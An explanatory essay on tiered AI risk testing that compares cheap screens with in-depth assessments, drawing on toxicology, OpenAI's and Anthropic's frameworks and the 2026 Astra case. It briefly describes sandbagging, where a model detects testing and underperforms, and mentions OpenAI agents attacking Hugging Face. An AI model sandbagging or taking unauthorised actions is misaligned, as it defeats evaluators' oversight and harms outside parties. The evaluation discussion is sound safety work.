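# Tiered testing for AI risk: cheap screening before costly in-depth assessment

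## Tiered testing and the terms used to judge it

Tiered testing is a way to look for hazards when there are too many cases to study each one closely. Testers run a cheap, fast test, called the screen, on every case. They reserve a slower, more costly in-depth study for cases that meet a stated condition, called the escalation rule, which is usually a flag from the screen. Chemical regulators have used tiered testing for decades. Companies that build advanced AI models now do something similar when they check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

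A laboratory checking whether a new industrial chemical might cause cancer can begin with the Ames test, which the biochemist Bruce Ames developed in the 1970s. The test uses bacteria that cannot grow without histidine, an amino acid, unless a mutation restores their ability to make it. A technician exposes the bacteria to the chemical, waits about two days and counts the colonies. Extra colonies mean that the chemical causes mutations, and many chemicals that cause mutations also cause cancer. But the test does not show whether the chemical causes tumours. To find out, toxicologists give it to hundreds of rats and mice for about two years and then examine their organs, which costs millions of dollars.

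One worry about the large language models of 2025 is that they could coach a beginner through making a virus. The screening test for this risk is a set of questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes one such set, the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of 322 questions from virologists with doctorates about the know-how that laboratory work requires. By 2025 the leading models were outscoring human experts on tests of this sort.

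*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a costly in-depth test in which 153 novices worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the core steps of producing a virus, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may still have helped a little. More people in the model group managed to keep cells growing (68.8% against 55.3%), and a pooled estimate put the gain on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no gain.

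The Ames test and the question set both quickly and cheaply measure something that tends to accompany the harm, but neither shows whether the harm would follow.

### Hazard, risk and what a flag means

Toxicologists distinguish hazard, the capacity to do harm, from risk, which is how likely and how severe the harm is given people's exposure. Acid in a drum is a serious hazard but poses little risk while the drum stays sealed. The Ames test provides evidence only about hazard, because it doesn't measure how much of the chemical anyone will breathe or swallow.

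For AI models, the hazard is a dangerous ability. The risk also depends on who gets access, which safeguards are in place and what else an attacker would need. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, notes that automated tests ignore obstacles such as restricted access to hazardous materials. In-depth studies can leave out obstacles too. A trial that gives participants a working laboratory, for example, does not test whether an attacker could get one. Evaluators also cannot observe the harm itself. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they cannot see whether an amateur could really build a bioweapon with AI, but they can see whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen.

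Screening identifies a possible risk, and confirmation establishes whether it is real. The two can give very different results, as an Amazon study shows. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with limited scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with a model and some with only a search engine. Specialists then graded the plans. By one measure, expert-quality instructions appeared across the domains, but a statistical comparison of the graded plans confirmed a material gain from the model only in the radiological domain. Treating the expert-quality instructions as proof of danger would have overstated the evidence in the other three.

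### Counting hits and misses

The usual terms for judging a screen come from medicine, and a small table is the easiest way to explain them. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 chemicals, of which 50 are truly hazardous (the figures are invented).

| | Truly hazardous | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen flags | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Screen clears | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

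Prevalence is the share of hazardous cases among all those tested, here 5%. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous cases that the test flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it clears, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The 10 hazardous chemicals that the screen clears are false negatives, and the 95 harmless ones that it flags are false positives.

Two other measures describe how far a test result can be trusted. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are hazardous, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are harmless, here 855 of 865, or about 99%. So a reasonably accurate test can produce flags that are wrong about 70% of the time. It still saves a great deal of work, because the regulator now has 135 chemicals to study in depth instead of 1,000.

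Predictive values depend on prevalence as well as on the test:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If half of the 1,000 chemicals are hazardous, the same test's positive predictive value rises to 89% and its negative predictive value falls to 82%, so nearly one in five cleared chemicals is hazardous. AI models keep improving, and if a larger share of models in each generation has a dangerous ability, a clean result from an unchanged screen becomes less reliable each time.

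Testers can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the score at which the screen flags a case. Lowering this threshold catches more hazardous cases but also flags more harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may lean towards sending too many models for further study, since missing a capability is worse than doing an unnecessary assessment.

These terms are hard to apply to AI. Toxicologists can run the Ames test on chemicals whose effects in rodents they already know and count the misses. AI evaluators have no comparable set of models whose risk is already established, so claims about a screen's sensitivity mostly rest on judgement. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Epoch AI judges that a poor score on biology question sets is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is very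 hard to interpret. Epoch AI therefore trusts the negative predictive value of these tests and leaves their positive predictive value open. The laboratory result of Hong and colleagues is consistent with that view, at least for the models of mid-2025.

### The kinds of AI evaluation and what they cost

Automated question sets are the cheapest kind of test. They measure what a model knows and whether it can reason about a described situation. LAB-Bench, for example, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on reading the biological literature, interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. The developer's staff or an outside group can run a question set, and software scores the answers. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that mostly automated assessments like these take days. They usually cost little, though long inputs raise the cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a research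 team that spent $5,000 testing how GPT-4 handled very long texts. A question set cannot reproduce the exchanges between a person and a model working together over weeks.

In agentic tasks, the model reads files, runs commands, sees what failed and tries again, perhaps to repair a program or break into a practice server. These tests measure whether the model can complete a job, and they too need little human labour once built. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected the fees for 242 runs. One run of a 50-task software test cost a median of $163, and putting a single system through a whole suite of tests cost about $800. Individual software tasks cost from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and the software around it. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass of a harder software test with the most expensive model at more than $2,200. These figures come from general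 tests of coding, browsing and similar work, so they indicate only the order of magnitude of the cost of a test for dangerous abilities. Developers also rarely run a test just once.

In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or security researchers act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Unlike a fixed question set, they can follow up a half-useful answer. They can also use details too sensitive to publish in a test, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the method more accurate for that reason, though it takes more labour. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessments combining automated tests with manual work and expert review take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. Zhang points out that the findings depend on who the experts are and what resources they have.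 Gupta and colleagues add that red-teaming can prove a dangerous ability exists without showing that ordinary users would gain from it. Automated agents now do some red-teaming too, which brings the cost down towards that of agentic tasks. They can try thousands of variations of an attack, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Uplift trials compare what people achieve with a model and without it. They are the only one of these methods that measures the effect on people, and they vary widely in size. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 contracted participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Anthropic's model Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. For *RCTs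 for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies on various subjects. The studies discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues scheduled close to 24,000 hours of participants' time, not counting staff, equipment and materials. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that studies this large are feasible for every model.

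The outcome a trial measures matters as much as the method. Zhang reports another trial from 2026, in which novices with models from roughly the same period answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with internet search. Hong and colleagues, however, could not establish that models helped at all with laboratory work. A short trial with written plans may therefore cost less than a long red-teaming exercise, but a developer may learn less from it than its label suggests. Developers often use several methods on the same model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the public report on that model's testing, covers automated evaluations, expert red-teaming and two uplift trials for biology.

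### Thresholds, elicitation and the harness

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said that it needs stronger safeguards. Developers define these thresholds in words. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as having that ability, so the company now tests whether a model can replace or meaningfully speed up expert researchers. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that the earlier Mythos 5 fell short of this higher threshold, but called this judgment "much less clear" than for previous models.

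Test results don't come in these terms. A developer that wants an automatic trigger therefore also needs an indicative threshold, which is a score on an automated test, chosen in advance, that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic has since February 2026 put less weight on yes-or-no judgments about whether a model has reached its thresholds and more on overall risk.

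Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, and a test score means little without it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may score low because it refused, even if it has the ability. The Frontier Model Forum describes the remedies: versions of the model that seldom refuse, extra training on the subject of concern, better prompts, and more computing time for each answer. How much elicitation is enough depends on what a real attacker could do.

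The harness is the software around the model in a test. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and controls what happens after a failed attempt. Ndzomga examined whether a shortened set of tasks could stand in for a full test across 33 harnesses. The short version kept systems in nearly the right order even when the harness was new, but it predicted their actual scores much less accurately. The share of the variation it explained fell from 90% to 65%. That loss matters for a safety screen because an indicative threshold is a score, while a public ranking needs only the order.

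### How a model differs from a molecule

Developers update AI models, adjust safety filters and alter settings, sometimes while a trial is running, whereas a chemical such as benzene stays the same from one test to the next. Paskov and colleagues class these changes as a problem that arises with language models and has little precedent in earlier trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds a weakness in many existing guidelines, which assume that the treatment stays fixed.

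Unlike a molecule, a model may also notice signs that it is being tested and perform below its real ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. In guidance that uses examples from early 2025 models, the Frontier Model Forum did not yet consider unprompted sandbagging a significant risk, although some developers were already cross-checking answers and reasoning to detect it.

An AI model, unlike a molecule, can gain abilities from new tools. A model that fails a test today may pass the same test next year, without any change to the model, because someone has released better software to connect it to. Attackers can also combine two models with different weaknesses. The Forum therefore suggests that developers leave a safety margin or treat a result as valid for a limited time.

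Regulators and developers who agree that cheap tests are needed can still disagree about what should follow them. One view is that they should screen everything, study in depth only what the screen flags, and base the decision on the in-depth study. Another is that a flag is enough reason to restrict a chemical or add safeguards to a model, without waiting for confirmation. A third is that some cases should get an in-depth study whatever the screening result, because a cheap test cannot be trusted to clear them.

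## The case for screening everything and studying in depth only what is flagged

Supporters of screening first argue that experts, laboratories and time are limited, and that most of the cases waiting for study will turn out to be harmless. By running a cheap test on every case, a regulator or developer can decide where to send the experts. Every case also gets at least one look, including those nobody had reason to suspect.

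In the invented example of 1,000 chemicals, screening lets the regulator find nearly six times as many hazards on the same budget for in-depth studies. Suppose it can afford 135 of these studies, and that they always give the right answer. If it picks chemicals at random, it can expect to find about 7 of the 50 hazardous ones. If it studies the 135 that the screen flagged, it finds 40, although about 70% of the flags are false. The screen misses 10 hazardous chemicals, while random selection would miss about 43.

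### The backlog of untested chemicals

In September 1980 the US government's National Toxicology Program asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, how much testing the chemicals in people's surroundings still needed and how to decide which to study first. The council answered in *Toxicity Testing* (1984).

Chemists knew of more than five million substances, according to an estimate in the National Academies Press edition of the National Research Council's report. The Council's committees narrowed these to 65,725 listings of substances to which people might be exposed, including pesticides, cosmetics, drugs, food additives and industrial chemicals. That was still far too many to review. The National Academies Press summary describes how the committees randomly drew 675 substances, and then 100 from those with at least a minimum of toxicity data. For each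 of the 100, they asked which tests the substance needed, which had already been done and how well, and whether the results were good enough to judge the danger to people. They used the answers to estimate the testing needs of the whole list. The Council concluded that many chemicals in common use had not been tested enough for a complete judgement of their hazards.

The review also showed how much expert time in-depth study takes. Collecting and interpreting the existing data on 100 substances took thousands of hours over three years, and the dossiers filled about two cubic metres. At that pace, the full list would take nearly 2,000 years, not counting any new experiments.

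The committees also had to work out how an agency should choose from a large pool of substances that toxicologists knew little or nothing about. They had to judge how well testing procedures predict harm and how serious the possible effects would be, and they modeled the decisions to show how an agency could set priorities.

The National Research Council's *Toxicity Testing for Assessment of Environmental Agents* (2006) distinguishes tiered testing from two other approaches. A battery is a fixed set of tests applied to every chemical in a group. In tailored testing, toxicologists choose tests based on what they already know about a chemical's uses, suspected effects and way of acting in the body. Screening everything and then studying the flagged cases uses a battery as the first tier. Tailored testing may waste less effort on a familiar chemical, but it depends on someone already suspecting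 a problem.

The backlog remained thirteen years after the 1984 report, when the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that even the most basic toxicity results were missing from the public record for nearly 75% of the top-volume chemicals in commercial use. The Fund is a campaigning group, and companies may have held results that they did not publish. Still, the public could not find even the results of a cheap test for most of these heavily used chemicals. The strongest practical argument for a uniform screen is that many cases get no test at all without one.

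### OpenAI's Scalable Evaluations and Deep Dives

For AI developers, the main constraint on testing is time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its rules for managing dangerous abilities, says that new reasoning techniques let the company improve models with less training than before, and so release them more often. OpenAI therefore wants automated tests that can keep up, along with occasional deeper studies to check the tests.

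The framework covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it would significantly worsen an existing danger, for example by giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it would create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development.

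OpenAI's scope includes every frontier model it plans to release and any AI agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. An older model comes back into scope if its circumstances change enough, for instance if OpenAI publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A smaller version of a model that stayed below the High threshold usually needs no new safety measures. "Everything" therefore means every model with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards do not already cover.

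OpenAI then screens each of these models with the Scalable Evaluations, a set of automated tests that each have an indicative threshold. The biological tests follow five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its strongest settings and the best available harness. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might later do when others use it.

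The scores go into a Capabilities Report, together with anything that affects how to read them, such as doubts about a test's reliability. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which has three options:

- It can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards.
- It can decide that the model has not crossed one. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action.
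- It can ask for a Deep Dive if it needs more evidence.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Setting the indicative thresholds beforehand makes it harder for a team under pressure to decide, after seeing a worrying score, that it is acceptable. But the framework still leaves much to judgement. The group weighs the scores alongside the rest of the evidence, and a high score does not automatically lead to an in-depth study, since the group can go straight to safeguards.

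Deep Dives are in-depth studies that can include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory trials, assessments by outside evaluators and anything else the group requests. They help assess particular models and also validate the Scalable Evaluations, and OpenAI plans to run them periodically for that second purpose. This validation is an important part of the case for screening first, because a cheap test may become a less reliable indicator of danger as models change, and a developer that never compares it with a better test would not notice.

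OpenAI says it invests in tests that give "high precision and high recall" indications of whether a model has reached a threshold. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall for sensitivity. The screen in the example has a recall of 80% but a precision of only about 30%. Moving its cutoff would generally raise one and lower the other, so a developer that wants both needs a better test. If the same screen cleared 99% of harmless chemicals instead of 90%, and still caught 80% of the hazardous ones, its precision would rise to about 81%.

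OpenAI gives no figures for the precision or recall of its own tests, so the phrase is better read as an aim than a result. Deep Dives could help supply both figures, but only if OpenAI sometimes studies models that passed the screen. Studying only flagged models shows how many flags were false, but not how many dangerous models the screen missed.

OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model in 2026 followed this process. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the model, which it had not yet released. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right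 tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The further work took 25 days, far less than the two years of a rodent study, and confirmed the early warning. This is encouraging for the approach, but it is only one case. It also doesn't show whether the screen misses dangerous models, because a dangerous model that passed the screen would not have led to an announcement.

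By then OpenAI was already revising the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the breach, OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI appears not to have released a new version by the start of December 2026. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as those of the EU AI Act and does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

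OpenAI has nevertheless changed its procedures. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before it moves to the public. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. A developer willing to accept slower releases has more time for in-depth studies, which weakens the argument that there isn't enough time for them.

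### Anthropic's preliminary and comprehensive assessments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, May 2025) used a different screen before in-depth testing. Staff first checked whether a model was much more capable than the last one they had studied thoroughly. If it was not, they could rely largely on the earlier study.

Under this preliminary assessment, a model counted as "notably more capable" if it met either of two conditions. The first was an improvement on automated tests in fields relevant to the risks, equivalent to at least four times the effective compute of the earlier model. Effective compute combines the amount of calculation used in training with improvements in the training method. A new model trained with twice as much calculation and a method twice as efficient would count as four times ahead if its test results improved to match. Anthropic called the measure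 fairly new and said it might switch to a different one.

The other condition was that six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. The condition also applied to existing models, so an old model could become due for a full assessment because people had found better ways to use it.

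The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at their discretion. The policy stated that "no further testing is necessary" for any other model below the standard.

Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had gone through the full assessment, not necessarily the last one it had released, so that small increases in compute would add up. Suppose each of three new models has 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before. The first has 1.6 times the compute of the last fully assessed model and the second about 2.6 times, so neither needs a full assessment. The third has about 4.1 times and does need one. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, the series would never have led to a full assessment, however long it continued.

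The saving depends on the assumption that danger does not rise sharply between one full assessment and the next. Anthropic partly allowed for such a rise. If a model fell just below a capability threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

A model that met either condition went through the comprehensive assessment, which had four parts. Anthropic had to describe the most likely and most serious ways someone could misuse the model, and argue convincingly that it had not left out any substantial risk. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a low score reflected the model's limits rather than a fault in the test. It had to show that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker could not get sufficiently useful help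 from a version of the model without safety training. Finally, it had to forecast informally how far results might improve before the next full round.

Anthropic wanted all this done within about a month. It then reported the findings to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

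The policy also allowed a shortcut for one risk, that models might do AI research by themselves. The lower of the two thresholds for this risk was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic considered a model to be below this threshold if it could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, reasoning that a model that fails at the easier work will also fail at the harder work. The shortcut saves effort only while models still fail the easier tasks.

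Anthropic had to carry out the full assessment once a model met one of the conditions, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could choose whether to ask for a Deep Dive. But OpenAI tested every model in scope for dangerous abilities, while Anthropic could stop after comparing general progress in the relevant fields. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced this structure in February 2026.

### Choosing which models need a closer look

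Outside advisers have recommended the same order. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* endorses an earlier proposal by Barrett and colleagues to start with public question sets and then have a red team examine any model whose score suggests a high potential for misuse. On this view, a developer can accept the question sets' lower accuracy if most of the errors are false alarms, because the red team will correct those but won't examine models that the questions wrongly clear.

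Researchers usually give a model's effect in an uplift trial as a range, because a small trial cannot measure it precisely. If the range includes the level of risk that the developer considers intolerable, the same report recommends a larger trial, because the first has not settled whether the risk is that high.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence with three levels. Developers first compare a new model with earlier ones, mostly on automated tests. If that does not settle the matter, they test whether the model can overcome specific obstacles that experts think hold attackers back, such as a lack of laboratory technique. If it seems to overcome all of them, they simulate a large part of an attack, for example in a laboratory uplift trial with novices. The Forum treats this sequence as a general guide, since developers often run the assessments in parallel. It also suggests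 running the largest simulations periodically and applying the results to similar models, so one expensive study can cover several releases.

Developers do some of the sorting before a model exists. A developer with many research groups may exempt models from these assessments if their training uses less than a set amount of computation. The Forum makes an exception for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences, which may be dangerous even when small. For larger projects, developers consider whether the model will be a major launch in their most capable series, whether its design uses computation much more efficiently, and whether it will handle new kinds of input, such as images. If they expect a model to perform well below the leading models on general reasoning and practical tasks, they usually skip the assessments for dangerous abilities.

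The Forum regards this early sorting as sufficient evidence of lower risk. But it is weaker evidence than a test because it can rest on developers' expectations about a model, so a developer that sorts its models this way has not really screened them all.

When a model outperforms its predecessors, the Forum considers how close it is to a capability threshold and how well test scores predict real ability. If the model is far below the threshold, even a large measurement error would not matter much, so a modest improvement need not lead to further study. Near the threshold, a small rise in the score could be important. Many developers do a fuller assessment anyway after a fixed amount of improvement or a fixed period, in case the scores have missed something.

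Developers can also look for warning signs during training. The Forum recommends investigating at once if a model improves much faster than earlier ones did. It gives similar advice about surprisingly low scores, because they may mean that the test is faulty or the model is sandbagging. A screen that flags only high scores would pass such a model as harmless.

Developers can use perplexity at this stage, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Staff can measure it on scientific writing before the model is ready to answer test questions, so it is one of the earliest signs of progress and one of the least expensive to measure.

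OpenAI wants all developers to share limits based on perplexity and other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, propose that a company should have to show it has adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a limit. A shared measure would extend screening from one company's models to the whole industry. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its own internal code.

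## The case for acting on a flag without waiting for confirmation

OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its warning about Astra, and in the meantime it had to decide how to handle the model. Supporters of acting on a flag argue that a developer should treat a flagged model as dangerous at once, if the harm that safeguards are likely to prevent outweighs the burden they impose. A later in-depth study may show that the developer can relax the safeguards, or that the model is close to the next threshold and needs stronger ones.

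The regulator in the invented example has 135 flagged chemicals, of which 40 are hazardous. Suppose the in-depth studies take two years, restricting a chemical costs $1 million a year and prevents all its harm, and an unrestricted hazardous chemical does $10 million of harm a year. Restricting all 135 chemicals for two years costs $270 million, including $190 million for the 95 harmless ones. Leaving them all on sale until the studies finish costs $800 million in harm. On these figures, the regulator should restrict all the flagged chemicals before the studies finish, even though most of the flags are false.

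More generally, safeguards are worth having when

probability of hazard × harm the safeguards would prevent > cost of the safeguards

In the example, a chemical is worth restricting if it has more than a 10% chance of being hazardous. A flagged chemical has a 30% chance, and a cleared one about 1%. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for AI models. But an epidemic would do so much damage that even a small chance that a model would help cause one could justify a filter on biology questions.

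### Anthropic's rule for unresolved cases

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as above a capability threshold unless the comprehensive assessment showed otherwise.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All its models had to meet at least ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required defences against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft by more capable groups, such as organised criminals. When Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed ASL-3, it had to move the model up to that level and, in parallel, run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4, so the extra testing did not delay the ASL-3 safeguards.

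If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem was theft. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place.

Under this rule, Anthropic had to add safeguards unless it had evidence that a model was safe without them, whereas a developer that waits for confirmation adds them only after finding evidence of danger. The two approaches lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic expected such cases to be common, and warned that there might be a long period when it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either.

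The rule also reduces a developer's incentive to test weakly. If safeguards depend on proof of danger, a test that finds little saves the developer money. Under Anthropic's rule, a weak test should fail to clear the model. But Anthropic was still judging itself, because its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough.

Anthropic's rule applied only after the comprehensive assessment, so a flag from the preliminary assessment did not by itself require new safeguards.

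### Precautionary decisions in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had cleared the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but thought one of the next few might need more protection, and began preparing then. Adopting the safeguards early gave it time to test and improve them before they became essential. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 and said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

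These safeguards were fairly narrow. Separate programs checked users' questions and the model's answers to block extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not single facts that anyone could look up. Anthropic reported only a moderate increase in computing costs, though the filters could sometimes block harmless questions. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which would slow a thief trying to copy such a large file.

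Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It acted because earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High. Each new model might be only slightly better than the last, but several small improvements could together bring a model to the threshold.

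The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about failed virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than the earlier models but worse than the median expert. On ten questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version that seldom refused. OpenAI therefore had more than a screening result, but it did not wait for a trial that could measure how much novices gained.

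Boaz Barak of OpenAI said publicly that releasing the model without these precautions would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). The precautions included refusing suspicious requests and sending some of them to experts for review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the decision in its *Risky Business* as a precaution that other developers should copy.

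OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. It had judged the previous model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High but expected its models to cross the threshold soon. It added automated monitoring for GPT-5.3-Codex and reserved the most advanced abilities for trusted users, according to Fortune (2026).

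### Astra from 7 August to 1 September 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It had not yet classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but it began restricting the model immediately. With ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had applied the High label before it was sure they warranted it.

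OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security standards, including isolated test environments and limits on access to networks and tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had already required monitoring when its most capable models used tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. From 7 August it extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. The monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covered. On 18 August a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

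Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the Astra delay possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The flag explains only part of the slowdown. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. It linked these pauses to both the flag and the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra.

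By 1 September, OpenAI had much stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks that use known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

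OpenAI then tested Astra on well-protected software in an assessment led by experts. The model built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the computer's browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. These results were much closer to the definition of Critical than a benchmark score is.

OpenAI restarted the large training run without waiting for the final designation, because the new safety and security requirements were in place. The run resumed on 28 August, four days before OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. The designation mattered more for the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview*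 (2026) describes continued monitoring for unauthorised actions whenever outside users had the model use tools, at "significant compute cost".

The Astra case supports acting early. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have worked with a Critical model for more than three weeks with fewer protections. But the decision is easy to defend in hindsight because the flag was correct. An incorrect flag would have caused many of the same delays without preventing any harm.

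### When safeguards become expensive

The argument is strongest when safeguards are affordable. Introducing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had put ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. It was less confident about higher levels, citing a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". A developer that cannot build the safeguards its policy requires can comply only by stopping development. Stopping costs far more than a filter, and may prevent less harm than expected if competitors carry on.

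One reply is that the possible harm also grows at higher thresholds, so expensive safeguards can still be worthwhile. Developers also have options between carrying on as before and stopping altogether. OpenAI let some work with Astra continue, paused the rest, and resumed jobs as they met the new standards. This was possible because OpenAI could build adequate protections within weeks. If nobody knows how to build them, a pause has no clear end, so the developer has a much stronger reason to check whether the flag is correct before pausing.

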